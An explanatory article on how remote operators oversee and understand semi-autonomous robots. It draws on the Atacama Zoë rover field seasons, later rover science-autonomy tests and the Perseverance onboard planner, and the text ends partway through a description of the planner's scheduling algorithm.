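# Human oversight of semi-autonomous robots in remote field operations: seeing and understanding what the robot decides

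## Remote robots, their operators and the limits on what can be seen

A semi-autonomous robot makes some decisions itself, within goals and limits that people set. Such robots explore places that people cannot easily reach or should not enter, such as the surface of Mars, deserts used to simulate Mars, the sea floor, tunnels and damaged nuclear plants. A robot's operators are the people who command it, supervise it or interpret its data from a distance. Some are engineers, and others are scientists, such as geologists or microbiologists, who plan the robot's work but may know little about robotics. They all depend on what the robot sends back, which is usually much less than a person standing beside it would see.

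For a long time the operator's main job was steering. Some robots now do much of the steering themselves, which has changed the operator's job more than it has reduced it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes people's work as well as taking over some of it. An operator who no longer picks each turn has to work out afterwards which way the robot went, what it left undone and why.

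### What the robot does itself, and how much

A single number cannot fully describe how autonomous a robot is, though the best-known scale, Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, encourages people to use one. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate one stage heavily and leave another to people. Shneiderman (2020), in a text hosted by the STS Roundtable, accepts that the stages refine the older scale but objects that they still imply full automation is the goal. He also criticises one-dimensional scales for assuming that more automation must mean less human control.

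For field robots, it is convenient to merge the first two stages and speak of sensing, planning and acting, each at low, moderate or high autonomy. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, considered both types and levels of autonomy when they studied how well people understood Zoë, a rover being tested in Chile's Atacama Desert. The table below roughly describes the levels, though real robots often fall between two columns.

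| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The robot records what the plan lists; people interpret it | The robot maps obstacles from its own images | The robot recognises something of interest and measures it further |
| Planning | People write every step in order | People set goals and limits; the robot chooses a route or a time | The robot chooses among goals or adds new ones |
| Acting | A person commands each movement | The robot runs a sequence and stops at a fault | The robot recovers from many faults and carries on |

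A single robot can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PIXL, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover. People choose the rock, but the sensing is highly autonomous. PIXL detects points of interest in its readings of the rock's composition and measures for longer there.

### Delayed command and live supervision

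Operators work with distant robots in two main ways. In delayed command, they write a plan, send it to the robot (the uplink), and wait while the robot carries it out unseen. They then judge the result from the data the robot sends back (the downlink), including telemetry (the robot's own measurements and status records). In live supervision, they watch the robot work and can step in.

Operators on Earth cannot control a robot on Mars in real time. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, so a question and its answer take 6 to 44 minutes even when every antenna is free. In practice the wait is longer. Stubbs (2008) notes in *Robot-Proxy Grounding* that people and robots in space exploration may exchange data only once or twice a day. Part of the reason is the route the data take. When Perseverance arrived in 2021,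 every picture it took reached Earth through a spacecraft orbiting Mars, according to *NASA's Perseverance Drives on Mars' Terrain for First Time*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA. The rover can send data to an orbiter at up to 2 megabits per second, but only during the minutes when the orbiter is overhead. Its direct link to Earth runs at hundreds or a few thousand bits per second.

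On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in one sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The drive lasted about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The rover's average speed was therefore about 1.6 metres a minute. If it had streamed its camera view straight to Earth, and an engineer had seen a hazard and sent a stop command at once, the rover would still have travelled about 9 to 69 metres further before the command arrived.

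Desert trials usually copy these conditions deliberately, keeping the scientists far away, so teams have to budget bandwidth. In the 2004 trials in the Atacama, stereo panoramas took an average of 67% of the available bandwidth in the first week and 72% in the second. Every large picture displaced other data from which the scientists might have learned more about the rover itself.

Live supervision has shorter delays but other problems. *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) describes robots working behind thick concrete at nuclear sites or under rubble after a disaster, where the barrier severely reduces bandwidth. A cable is often not a solution because it can snag. The operator sees through a camera on the robot, with a restricted view and a poor sense of depth. Distance adds almost no delay in these places, but the link has no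 typical data rate because it changes with each wall and bend and can drop out completely.

Radio does not carry far under water, so an untethered vehicle communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A message to a vehicle 3 kilometres away takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another 2. Acoustic modems at such ranges commonly carry between a few hundred bits and a few tens of kilobits per second, which is too little for ordinary live video.

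How much the operator does during live supervision also varies. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, place four modes along a continuum. In direct teleoperation, the operator sends speed and steering commands. The robot does more of the driving in safeguarded teleoperation, and more still in shared control. In supervised autonomy, it does most of the work while a person watches. Chiou and colleagues built a system in which the operator either drives with a joystick or clicks a point on a map and lets the robot choose the route. The operator can switch between the two with a button.

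Feng and colleagues also point out that the robot and its operator can disagree about whether the robot can cross a patch of ground. The robot judges from sensors on the spot, while the operator relies on incomplete and delayed pictures on a screen. Either may be right, and a faster link would only partly prevent these disagreements.

### What happened, and why

In an invented example, a rover receives a plan to drive 30 metres to a rock outcrop, photograph it and send the picture by evening. That evening's data contain a picture of bare gravel and a recorded position 22 metres from the start.

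The operators first want to know whether the rover really stopped at 22 metres or its wheels spun in sand and made the recorded distance wrong, and whether it took the picture at the end of the drive or on the way. Observability is how well an operator can tell, from the data the robot sends back, what the robot did and what state it and its surroundings were in. Xu and colleagues separate three things that are easily confused: the conditions people commanded, the conditions the machine realised, and the conditions the record shows. Here the command was 30 metres and the record shows 22, but the operators have to infer the distance actually driven.

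Missing data make it harder to infer what happened, because the event that disrupted the plan may also have prevented the robot from recording it. Stubbs compares this with silence among human colleagues. Catherine Cramton studied student teams spread over three continents and found that members struggled to interpret a partner's failure to reply. Scientists waiting for a rover's picture have the same problem, because the instrument may have broken or the rover may never have reached the place.

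Now suppose fuller telemetry shows that the rover drove 22 metres, stopped in working order with time and battery to spare, and photographed what was in front of it. The operators still do not know why it decided to stop. Its software may have classified the slope ahead as too steep, or mistaken a shadow for a boulder. It may have been keeping an energy reserve for the night, which is a constraint (a condition that a plan must satisfy). The operators would need a different plan for the next day in each case. An explanation is an account of why the robot did, or did not do, something. Transparency is broader and refers to how far an operator can follow the reasoning behind the robot's decisions. A good explanation of one stop may not help the operator follow the next decision.

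Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), who work on robots for offshore energy platforms, argue that people need to understand both what a system is doing and why. In their example, an operator sees on a display that an underwater vehicle is climbing in a spiral, asks a software assistant why, and learns that the vehicle is going up to get a GPS fix. Without that explanation, the operator could easily have mistaken the movement for a fault.

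An explanation can also accurately describe the robot's reasoning and still be wrong about the world. If the invented rover's wheels had slipped, its software might have calculated that it had covered all 30 metres and ended the drive 8 metres short. "Stopped because the target was reached" would then be a correct account of the decision, even though the rover had not reached the target. Operators need evidence of what happened on the ground as well as an account of the software's reasoning.

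A mental model is an operator's idea of how the robot behaves, used to predict what it will do. An operator who believes that the rover stops only for rocks will search a picture of gravel for a rock. Experience seems to shape these models strongly. Stubbs and colleagues interviewed museum staff who looked after a small demonstration rover, and followed eleven of them through three rounds. Statements about reliability made up 1.1% of the coded interview lines before the exhibit opened and 7.1% one to two weeks afterwards. Stubbs concluded that a robot's actual successes and failures may matter more to people than its advertised abilities. The group was small and did not plan missions, but field scientists are also long-term users who start with little knowledge of robots.

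Situation awareness is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator with a sound mental model of a rover can still have poor situation awareness if its pictures arrive late. Gaining situation awareness takes effort even over a live link. Stubbs cites studies of search-and-rescue exercises in which operators spent significantly more time assessing the state of the robot and its surroundings than navigating. The operators drove these robots by hand, so autonomy is not the only source of this effort.

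Common ground, a term from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation, is the knowledge and beliefs about a joint activity that the people in it take themselves to share. People build it by saying or showing something and then looking for signs that the other person has understood. In one of Clark's experiments, one person told a partner how to assemble a Lego model. The pairs worked much faster and more accurately when the instructor could see the partner's bricks, because the instructor noticed nods and misplaced pieces and changed the instructions mid-sentence.

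Delayed command removes that chance of correction. The term also applies only loosely to a machine, since a rover has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The practical test is whether the people's understanding of the task matches the information in the software. In Stubbs's account, the robot often receives only a list of actions, with no record of what the scientists hoped to learn. If the scientists behind the 30-metre plan would have accepted any clean rock face, but the plan contained only coordinates, the rover could have passed a suitable rock and sent back data on gravel.

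### How much robots decide today

Driving on Mars is the best-documented measure of robot autonomy. Xu and colleagues report in a November 2026 review that Perseverance drove about 90% of 32.1 kilometres with its autonomous navigation, though that distance is an older count. A paper on the navigation system, quoted in IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*, gives about the same share as of 28 October 2024. By 11 October 2026 the rover had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world, and Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* still puts the share at about 90%. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, used an earlier version of the software for about 5% of their distance.

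The 90% is a share of distance, not of decisions. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* describes how engineers plan each day of the rover's activities and operators mark areas it must stay inside or keep out of. Within those bounds, the software checks the terrain under each wheel separately and compares routes. In the table's terms, the rover's driving is highly autonomous in acting and moderately autonomous in planning, because people still set the destination.

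The decisions made by the Perseverance rover and those left to its operators are both changing. Until recently, the main limit on how far the rover could drive without instructions was its growing uncertainty about where it was. In 2026 it began to determine its own position on Mars, an upgrade that JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* compares to giving it GPS. An onboard planner that decides whether and when to run requested activities has extended the rover's choices beyond driving. The team has also automated some of the human route planning. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that generative AI chose the waypoints for drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, a job that people normally do. An operator trying to reconstruct one of those drives would have to account for two sets of automated choices, the waypoints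 and the path between them.

### What an operator needs in order to oversee

To oversee a robot, an operator has to notice that something has departed from the plan, understand what it was and why it happened, and predict what the robot will do next if left alone. The operator must also still be able to act on that knowledge. An intervention is any operator action that changes what the robot is doing or will do, from taking the joystick to cancelling the next day's drive.

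The two ways of working leave very different amounts of time for this. The supervisor of a robot in a tunnel may have only seconds, and may lose the link during them. The Mars team has hours to study a stop, but the stop is already over, and the team could have prevented it only through the limits it sent up beforehand. For example, someone worried about a patch of soft sand would have had to mark it as a keep-out area on the map the day before.

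## Finding where understanding breaks down: two field seasons in the Atacama Desert

The scientists who commanded Zoë in 2004 and 2005 often misread what the rover sent back, even though they had hours to study it. Stubbs and colleagues had one observer with the scientists in Pittsburgh and one or two with the rover and its engineers in Chile, which let them later compare what the scientists believed on a given day with what was happening in the desert.

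### The rover, the two teams and the notes

NASA paid for most of the Life in the Atacama project, which aimed to develop ways of exploring Mars by robot and to learn where life survives in the desert. *Life in the Atacama*, an overview of the field seasons, describes a rover called Zoë that could drive up to 10 kilometres a day. It had four wheels, solar panels, cameras on a mast and a spectrometer. A fluorescence imager under its body lit a patch of ground about 10 centimetres across with a flash and photographed the glow. Chlorophyll glows under the flash without dye, but DNA, proteins, lipids and carbohydrates show up only after dyes sprayed on the ground bind to them.

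The scientists were biologists, geologists and instrument specialists. They sent their plans to the engineers in Chile, who interpreted them, gave Zoë its commands, packaged the data by hand and sent it back. When the scientists misunderstood "the robot", they were therefore often misunderstanding both Zoë and the engineers.

Stubbs, whose 2008 thesis retells the study in detail, reports that the observers spent a combined 379 hours at the two sites in 2004 and 493 in 2005. They wrote field notes, took photographs, and collected emails, slides and robot plans. Observers at different sites deliberately spoke little to each other so that each would see events as the local team did.

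### Counting the problems

The researchers read the notes and picked out every error and miscommunication, such as a mistake in a plan or a disagreement about what a plan meant. They called these "problems". For each one, they asked whether the scientists and the robot had lacked mutual knowledge and, if so, what kind. For example, a problem might come from missing information about the rover's surroundings or from a lack of insight into its behaviour.

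They found 57 separate common-ground problems in two weeks of operations in 2004 and 91 in 23 days in 2005, or about four a day in both years. It is a little surprising that the rate didn't fall, because Zoë drove itself much better in 2005 and the engineers had started sending the scientists a daily report on what it had done. The scientists may have become confused about new things.

For 2005, Stubbs also counted individual instances, so a problem that recurred on several days could count several times. Of the 213 instances, 120 (56%) involved a lack of common ground.

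| Who lacked information | Instances in 2005 | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| The scientists | 63 | Wanting information they did not have (21), misunderstanding what the rover could do (13), wrong position estimates (12), bad plans (11) |
| The robot or the engineers | 45 | Misinterpreting a plan (18), not knowing a protocol (17) |
| Both sides | 12 | Differing ideas of the priorities (10) |
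| Other problems | 93 | Bad data (56), missing data (17), data nobody had requested (15) |

Bad data is the largest type, though Stubbs did not count it as a common-ground problem. Better explanations would not have prevented most of these cases, but they might have helped the scientists recognise them sooner.

The 45 instances in the second row show that misunderstanding went both ways. During the 2005 season, an observer in Chile recorded a remark by an engineer who was following the scientists' plan: "For some reason, they want another [panorama], so that's what I'll do now." The plan gave the action but not the reason for it. An engineer can at least notice an odd request and ask about it, but Zoë's software could not.

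### The image that glowed

In 2004 the scientists received a fluorescence image in which nearly half the frame seemed to be glowing. The glow could have meant life, a broken camera, or something nobody had thought of. The team spent nearly a day investigating before concluding that it was sunlight.

Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2006), in *Autonomous Rover Detection and Response Applied to the Search for Life*, explain how sunlight could reach the imager. The solar panels normally shaded the ground below, and the imager limited daylight by using exposures of only 20 millionths of a second, timed to the flash. But early in the morning and late in the evening, the sun was low enough to shine directly under the rover and overwhelm the signal. Their explanation concerns the 2005 season but fits the earlier image well. Anyone standing beside Zoë could have seen sunlight on the ground.

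More pictures would not necessarily have helped. Glasgow, Pudenz and colleagues (2005) separately observed the 2004 season and reported in *Observations of a science team during an advanced planetary rover prototype* how the scientists used the panoramas that filled most of the bandwidth. The scientists looked at 52% of the available information at full resolution, but the part they felt they needed to form an impression of the place made up only 18% of the bytes.

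### One metre or one and a half

The scientists often asked for a "context image" to see the surroundings of a fluorescence sample. This was a photograph, taken from the mast, of the patch of ground the imager had just examined. On day 3 of the 2005 season, a scientist found that one of these images showed the wrong patch. The engineers' report showed that Zoë had moved before taking it. "I'm not sure why that happened," the scientist said.

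The reason was a fixed routine in which the rover moved back half a metre after each fluorescence image and ploughed a mark in the ground. On the afternoon of day 4, two scientists realised that they might be photographing the plough mark instead of the sample. Two hours later, they had decided to change the plan so that the rover would drive forward 1 metre before the photograph instead of 1.5.

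The team used the new figure on days 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, though it went back to 1.5 metres for some commands on day 9. A context image went wrong again on day 10. On day 11 a scientist explained that they needed the plough mark as a marker, and that returning to the initial position did take 1.5 metres. The team used 1.5 metres on days 11 and 12, undoing a correction it had worked with for about a week.

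Here Zoë carried out the same steps in the same order each time, without making any choice of its own. A sketch of those steps would probably have cleared up the confusion on day 3. Instead, the scientists had to infer the routine from pictures and reports, and they made all the adjustments. The rover's software did not detect that the photographs were missing their target.

### Five ways to measure a drive

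The scientists also wanted to know exactly how far Zoë had travelled and exactly where it had collected each piece of data. They had up to four figures for any drive, none of which necessarily matched the true distance:

- the distance they measured on the map in the planning tool
- the distance printed in the readable version of the plan
- the distance that Zoë reported from its odometry
- Zoë's own estimate of how far it had travelled, which the team called telemetry.

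Each distance figure came from a different calculation. The project did not use GPS for navigation, because a Mars rover would not have it, so there was no simple way to check the figures against the distance on the ground.

Some of the scientists understood what the odometry and telemetry figures meant, but this did not help them much when they planned a route, because they measured distances in the planning tool, and those matched neither set of figures. One scientist said of the difficulty of writing plans, "This is a case of us thinking in numbers instead of in reality."

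In practice the team treated the engineers' report as the definitive source. Stubbs suggests this may have been because it was the only source of this information they could easily access. This was understandable but risky, because the report's numbers could still be inaccurate. A team needs to know which measurement each figure comes from before sending the rover back to a particular rock.

### The follow-ups that never came

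The longest-running puzzle of 2005 was about software that let Zoë respond to its own findings. Applying the dyes took time and used up a limited supply, so the engineers wanted the rover to save them for promising ground. Smith and colleagues describe how the software did this.

On a standard 180-metre drive, Zoë took a full set of fluorescence images at each end and stopped every 30 metres in between for a quicker check. At each of these five stops, it spent about 8 minutes spraying water, which strengthens the glow of chlorophyll in dry conditions, and taking a chlorophyll image. If the software put the probability of chlorophyll at 50% or more, the rover spent another 15 minutes on what the scientists called a follow-up, spraying the dyes and taking more images.

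To calculate the probability, the software divided the image into cells of 4 by 4 pixels and averaged the brightness in each, so that a single noisy pixel would not trigger a detection. It then converted each cell's brightness into a probability with a logistic curve, which in its usual form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bI))

where I is the average brightness and a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. The engineers chose these two values using two images of lichens that they had labelled by hand. Finally, the software combined the cells into one probability for the whole image. It assumed beforehand that any given cell had a 0.5% chance of containing chlorophyll, a figure that the engineers had also tuned by hand.

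Another rule allowed only the first three positive detections on a drive to trigger a follow-up, which made the duration easier to predict. Five quick checks and three follow-ups take about 85 minutes, whereas five follow-ups would have brought the total to 115.

At 10:20 p.m. on day 1, a scientist looking at a chlorophyll image asked why there had been no follow-up. An engineer working with the scientists agreed there should have been one. At 11:45 p.m. the engineer explained that the problem involved "round off" and "resource juggling". The rover always rounded fractional distances up, and the engineers had designed the algorithm for drives much longer than the 180 metres the scientists wanted as the standard.

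The scientists discussed missing follow-ups again on days 2, 3 and 4. The engineers in Chile knew that water on the rocks or sunlight under the rover sometimes interfered with the follow-up mechanism, but the scientists did not have this information. They judged the strength of the signal from the images and worked out what time of day the rover had taken each one, in case sunlight was the cause.

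On day 15, a scientist was puzzling over a drive that had produced three full image sets and three chlorophyll-only images, apparently with no follow-up. A colleague suggested that the software might be comparing the signal before and after some step in the process. An engineer replied that it used the raw signal values. The discussion continued but did not establish why the rover had behaved this way.

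In Pittsburgh, a missing follow-up looked much the same whatever had caused it, because the chlorophyll image arrived without the dye images. Another possible cause is the quota of three follow-ups. The rover used it up before the last stop on two of the five drives that Smith and colleagues analysed, but neither they nor Stubbs link it to the cases that puzzled the scientists. The quota is an unlikely explanation for day 15, because by the end of the mission the scientists' standard pattern included three full image sets regardless of what the rover detected. The three sets on that drive may therefore not have included any follow-ups that counted towards the quota.

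The software worked fairly well overall. Smith and colleagues tested it on 24 samples, of which the scientists judged 8 to contain photosynthetic organisms. The rover followed up 11 of the 24, including 7 of those 8. The samples it chose were 91% more likely to contain such organisms than samples chosen at random. In the slides for a March 2006 talk, Smith and colleagues listed "Scientists can tolerate hiccups!" among the conditions under which automatic follow-up could be very useful.

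Both accounts can be right, because a rule can save time on average even if the people relying on it cannot tell whether a particular missing follow-up was a correct negative, a missed lichen or a fault. Knowing which it was matters for the science as well as for the operators' peace of mind. Xu and colleagues point out that when ocean vehicles choose where to sample plankton, the resulting map is not an unbiased estimate of the whole area. Zoë's dye images have the same limitation, so biologists using them to estimate how common DNA was across the desert would have needed to know how the rover had chosen the samples, including when the choice had gone wrong.

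### From "what happened?" to "why?"

Stubbs and colleagues concluded that the kind of information people lacked changed with the robot's autonomy. In 2004, Zoë needed a lot of help, and engineers often drove it by hand. During regular operations in 2005, it could drive itself between places the scientists had chosen, but did little sensing or planning of its own. At these low to moderate levels of autonomy, the scientists mostly lacked context. They wanted to know what the rover had done, where it was and what conditions were like there.

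For parts of the 2005 season, the follow-up software raised the rover's sensing, planning and acting to a high level of autonomy. The scientists could then often see what the rover had done, but not why. Stubbs examined the common-ground problems from both years whose main cause was either missing context or a lack of transparency. The main cause shifted almost entirely from missing context during regular operations to a lack of transparency when the follow-up software was in use. The transparency problems also generally took more days to resolve.

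The engineers began sending the scientists a daily "robot report" in 2005 because of the trouble in 2004. It listed the actions Zoë had carried out, whether each had succeeded, which instruments had broken down, and other details of the situation. People in the desert could learn this by watching the rover and checking its records. When the scientists received a photograph of the wrong patch on day 3, they learned from the report almost at once that the rover had moved.

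The same report was available that week for the missing follow-ups, but it contained only facts about what had happened, not the reasons for the rover's measurements. Even an observer standing next to Zoë could have seen only that the sprayer did not release any dye, not whether the software had calculated a probability of 48% or 5%. The scientists had to look for clues in the data and ask engineers how the algorithm worked. Someone who knows how it works in general must still reconstruct what it did with a particular image, which is probably a large part of why these problems lasted longer.

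The line between "what" and "why" is less clear than this suggests. The scientist who noticed the misplaced context image on day 3 was asking a "why" question about a simple, fixed routine. Some of the missing follow-ups had physical causes, such as wet rocks, that someone at the site could have reported. Stubbs later addressed part of the problem with a robot proxy that responds to the scientists' plan as they write it, before the robot sets off.

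### How much weight the finding can bear

The study covers one project, one rover and about 37 days of operations. The evidence about high autonomy is even more limited, because the scientists used the follow-up software for only parts of one season. The software was also new, and new software that still has faults tends to confuse people. In a third season, the scientists might have asked fewer questions about the follow-ups even if the rover were just as autonomous.

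Comparing the two years is difficult because much else changed. Zoë's navigation improved, and it began spraying the dyes itself, which people following it had done by hand in 2004. The robot report was another change, and it especially complicates the study's main conclusion. If the report answered many of the "what" questions, "why" questions would have made up a larger share of the rest even if Zoë had been no more autonomous than before.

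The comparison within 2005 is more convincing. The same scientists had the same daily report for regular operations and for the follow-up software, and the two kinds of confusion overlapped on days 3 and 4, so the report alone cannot explain the change in balance there. But it still compares one familiar way of working with one new piece of software, with very few independent cases.

Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2006) offered another explanation in *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration*, an earlier report on the 2004 season. They attributed the problems to geographic distance and to the different perspectives of the disciplines involved. Both factors were present in both years, so they do not easily explain why the problems shifted from context to reasons. They may well explain much of the total number of problems, including cases where a biologist and a roboticist read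 the same plan differently.

The coding also relied on the judgement of the researchers developing the common-ground account, who decided which problems belonged to it and which cause was the most important. A missing follow-up caused by sunlight could reasonably be coded as missing context or lack of transparency, and a few such choices could change the balance considerably. Wettergreen also co-wrote the engineers' paper on the follow-up software, which gave the team valuable inside knowledge but made the study less independent of the project.

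The direction of the finding is believable because the follow-up incident shows how it happens. The software made a decision from numbers that the scientists never received. The size of the shift is much less certain, and the study cannot show that raising autonomy by a given amount would produce a given number of extra problems. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) argues that field comparisons of human-directed and autonomous exploration should specify the communication delay, the amount of expert work, the scientific objectives and the actions available. Another study of operators' understanding would need to keep these as constant as possible while varying the autonomy.

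### Zoë chooses its own stops

A later project gave the same rover much more freedom. *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration* (Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at two sites in Arizona in 2021 and one in Utah in 2022. Five scientists worked remotely and visited the sites only after finishing their conclusions. They gave Zoë a map of each site showing, for every area, the probabilities of six possible geological origins, such as lake sediment or alteration by hot water. The rover measured the minerals, updated the probabilities and drove to the most uncertain place within 50 metres.

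In Utah, Zoë made 4.5 science stops an hour when it chose them itself, compared with 0.5 when it waited for the scientists to direct each step. It also collected about three and a half times as many spectra an hour with its mast-mounted instrument.

In Arizona, however, an incomplete entry in Zoë's table of minerals and their possible origins repeatedly led the rover to the wrong conclusion. Kaolinite, a clay, can form through alteration by hot water or through weathering and soil processes, but the table included only the hot-water origin. Each time Zoë found kaolinite, it therefore gave too much weight to hot water. The team had kept the table short because computing time rose with the square of the number of minerals.

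The scientists had supplied that table themselves, so this problem differed from the one in the Atacama. They had access to the rule but did not see its effect. They received the data during the Arizona tests but did not look at the rover's updated map at each stop. Noe Dobrea and colleagues believe one more round of review would have exposed the error, and they call reviews between command cycles critical.

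Reviews also take time. Frequent contact with the scientists had slowed the rover in Arizona, so in Utah it sent its updated map and the day's data at the end of each day. The scientists checked the map against the data and could correct it before the next day's drive. This gave them a regular look at the conclusions behind the rover's choices, which the Atacama team had lacked. However, the study measured speed and scientific results, and did not test how well the scientists understood those choices. It supports daily review but does not show whether the shift from "what" to "why" happens elsewhere.

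### Using the method on an incident log

A team can use the same approach without 800 hours of observation. The steps below adapt the Atacama coding scheme to an ordinary incident log, with some additions to address its weaknesses.

1. Keep a separate log at each end of the link. Write down what people believe at the time, and leave it unchanged when the answer arrives.
2. Open an entry when someone sends a faulty plan, misreads data or cannot tell what the robot did or why. Include the questions that people ask each other across the room, because many of the Atacama problems first appeared that way.
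3. Compare the logs afterwards. Add what actually happened, as far as anyone can establish it, and who knew at the time.
4. Decide whether missing knowledge caused the problem. Ask whether it would still have occurred if everyone had had all the information held by any person or computer in the operation. A jammed camera would still have jammed, but the scientists would not have spent a week on the wrong driving distance.
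5. Record who lacked the knowledge: the operators, the robot and field team, or both.
6. Record what they lacked. It may be context, the reason for a decision, a standing fact about the robot's routines and abilities, or the purpose of a request. Allow more than one answer and mark the main one.
7. Note how autonomous the robot was in the task concerned, separately for sensing, planning and acting.
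8. Record when the problem began, when it ended and what ended it. "Never resolved" is a useful answer.

Coded in this way, the four Atacama incidents look like this:

| Incident | What the scientists mainly lacked | Where the answer was | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing image | Context: sunlight under the rover | On the ground beside Zoë | Nearly a day |
| Misplaced context images | A standing fact: the ploughing routine | In the rover's fixed sequence of actions | Day 3 to day 11 |
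| Conflicting distances | A standing fact: how each figure was calculated | Spread across several tools | An ongoing difficulty |
| Missing follow-ups | The reason for each decision, and some context | Partly in the software, partly with engineers in Chile | Day 1 to at least day 15 |

The team should count recurring problems in two ways, once as a single problem and once for each day they appear. The first count shows how many things need fixing, and the second shows which ones keep interrupting the work. Before comparing seasons, the team should divide both counts by the number of operating days or the number of decisions the robot made.

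A second person should code a sample of entries independently, ideally without seeing how autonomous the robot was at the time. Simple agreement can look better than it is, because two people who both choose "context" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders choose between "context" and "reason" for 40 entries and agree on 34, or 85%. If each chose "context" 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.64. That is reasonable agreement, but the coders should discuss the six disputed entries before anyone draws conclusions from a small difference between the two categories.

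Step 3 is the most useful for deciding what to fix. If someone in the field usually knew the answer, a better daily report may be enough. If the answer existed only inside the robot's software, the field team could not have reported it without first recovering it, so the robot needs to save a record of how it made the decision. Live supervision needs the same log with times in seconds or minutes, because an operator may have to act long before anyone has worked out the cause.

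## Telling an onboard planner what it may decide

Engineers wrote the rule that triggered Zoë's follow-ups, and the scientists had to work out from the results how it behaved. Perseverance's operators themselves set many of the limits on their rover's decisions for each plan. Since 5 October 2023 the rover has normally run under its onboard planner. The operators send a list of activities with constraints on each, and the planner turns the list into a schedule.

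### From fixed times to constraints

Earlier Mars rovers followed a timetable, as Perseverance did for its first two and a half years. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) shows the same day planned with a timetable and with constraints. In the timetable, a block of remote observations starts at 11:54:30, the rover cleans up after it at 13:05:38, and a drive starts at 13:12:34. With constraints, the observations may run between 11:30 and 13:30, should take about 53 minutes, and need a warm mast and camera. The drive has no set time but must start after the observations.

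The timetable allowed 71 minutes for work that should take 53. Operators allowed extra time because an activity that ran over could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. According to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022), teams chose durations long enough to keep such cancellations to fewer than one plan in 100. The longer durations left the rover with idle time. On the older Curiosity rover, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020).

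Idle time also drains the battery. Perseverance's nuclear power source runs constantly, but it generates less power than the rover uses while awake, even when idle. The battery therefore recharges only while the rover sleeps. If the rover finishes early and stays awake until 13:12, it uses energy it could have saved by sleeping.

People still choose the rover's activities. The onboard planner decides their timing, some of their order, the heating they need, and when the rover wakes and shuts down. For example, it can start the next activity early or put the rover to sleep.

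### What operators put into the plan

Operators write their plans in a shared web tool. Deliz, Connell and colleagues, in *COCPIT*, explain that it lets them either pin an activity to an exact time or constrain it more loosely. The main inputs are these:

| Input | What the operators specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Earliest and latest start, a cutoff, and sometimes a preferred start | Finish the pictures an hour before sunset |
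| Order | Which other activities must come first, and how they must have ended | Take pictures only after the drive |
| Equipment | What the activity uses, so that two activities do not need it at once | Only one activity may use the arm |
| Energy | Expected use, and a floor below which the battery must not fall | Keep enough charge for the night |
| Heating | Which parts must be warm before and during the activity | Warm the wheel motors before driving |
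| Optional status | Whether to run the activity only if resources allow | Extra pictures of the landscape |

A dictionary of activities supplies the equipment, the heating needs, and formulas for duration, energy and data, so operators don't have to enter them every day. Their daily work is mostly setting the time windows and the order of activities.

A small difference in how an order constraint is worded can change the rest of the rover's day. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes a test with a chain of activities, A to D, in which C could not run because its commands had never reached the rover. The planner also dropped D if D required C to have "finished", but ran D if it required C to have "finished or not been scheduled". The second wording keeps one lost activity from cancelling the later ones. Similarly, an operator who asks for pictures only if a drive succeeded will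 get none after a failed drive, which may be when the engineers most want them.

COCPIT warns when constraints contradict each other. If someone lengthens a drive so much that the pictures no longer fit before the next communications pass, a warning appears on the timeline. The tool cannot detect a constraint that is consistent with the others but is not what its writer meant. Deliz and colleagues point out that nobody can correct the final onboard schedule before the rover carries it out.

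An optional activity lets the planner decide whether to act as well as when. *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) describes two other kinds of choice in the design. An expanding activity, such as a drive, can continue until it reaches a time or energy limit. A switch group offers several versions of one activity, so the planner can pick a more demanding one if there is energy to spare.

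### Placing activities one at a time

The planner shares a 133-megahertz processor with about 90 other software tasks, and Agrawal and colleagues estimated that it would run several thousand times slower than on a laptop. They allowed 60 seconds for one run. The designers therefore chose a greedy method, in which the planner takes the activities in a set order, finds a place for each, and never moves or removes a placed activity during that run.

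One run goes roughly as follows.

1. The planner reads the rover's current state. It puts in the communications passes and any activities that are already about to start.
2. It takes the next activity on the list. For each constraint, it finds the valid intervals, which are the stretches of time when that constraint would hold for the activity's whole duration. It keeps only the times that all of them share:

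   V = V(time window) ∩ V(order) ∩ V(equipment) ∩ …

   If nothing is left, the activity stays out of the schedule.
3. Within the remaining times, it adds the heating and the waking period that the activity needs. It then checks the battery:

   E(t) = E(0) + energy generated up to t − energy used up to t

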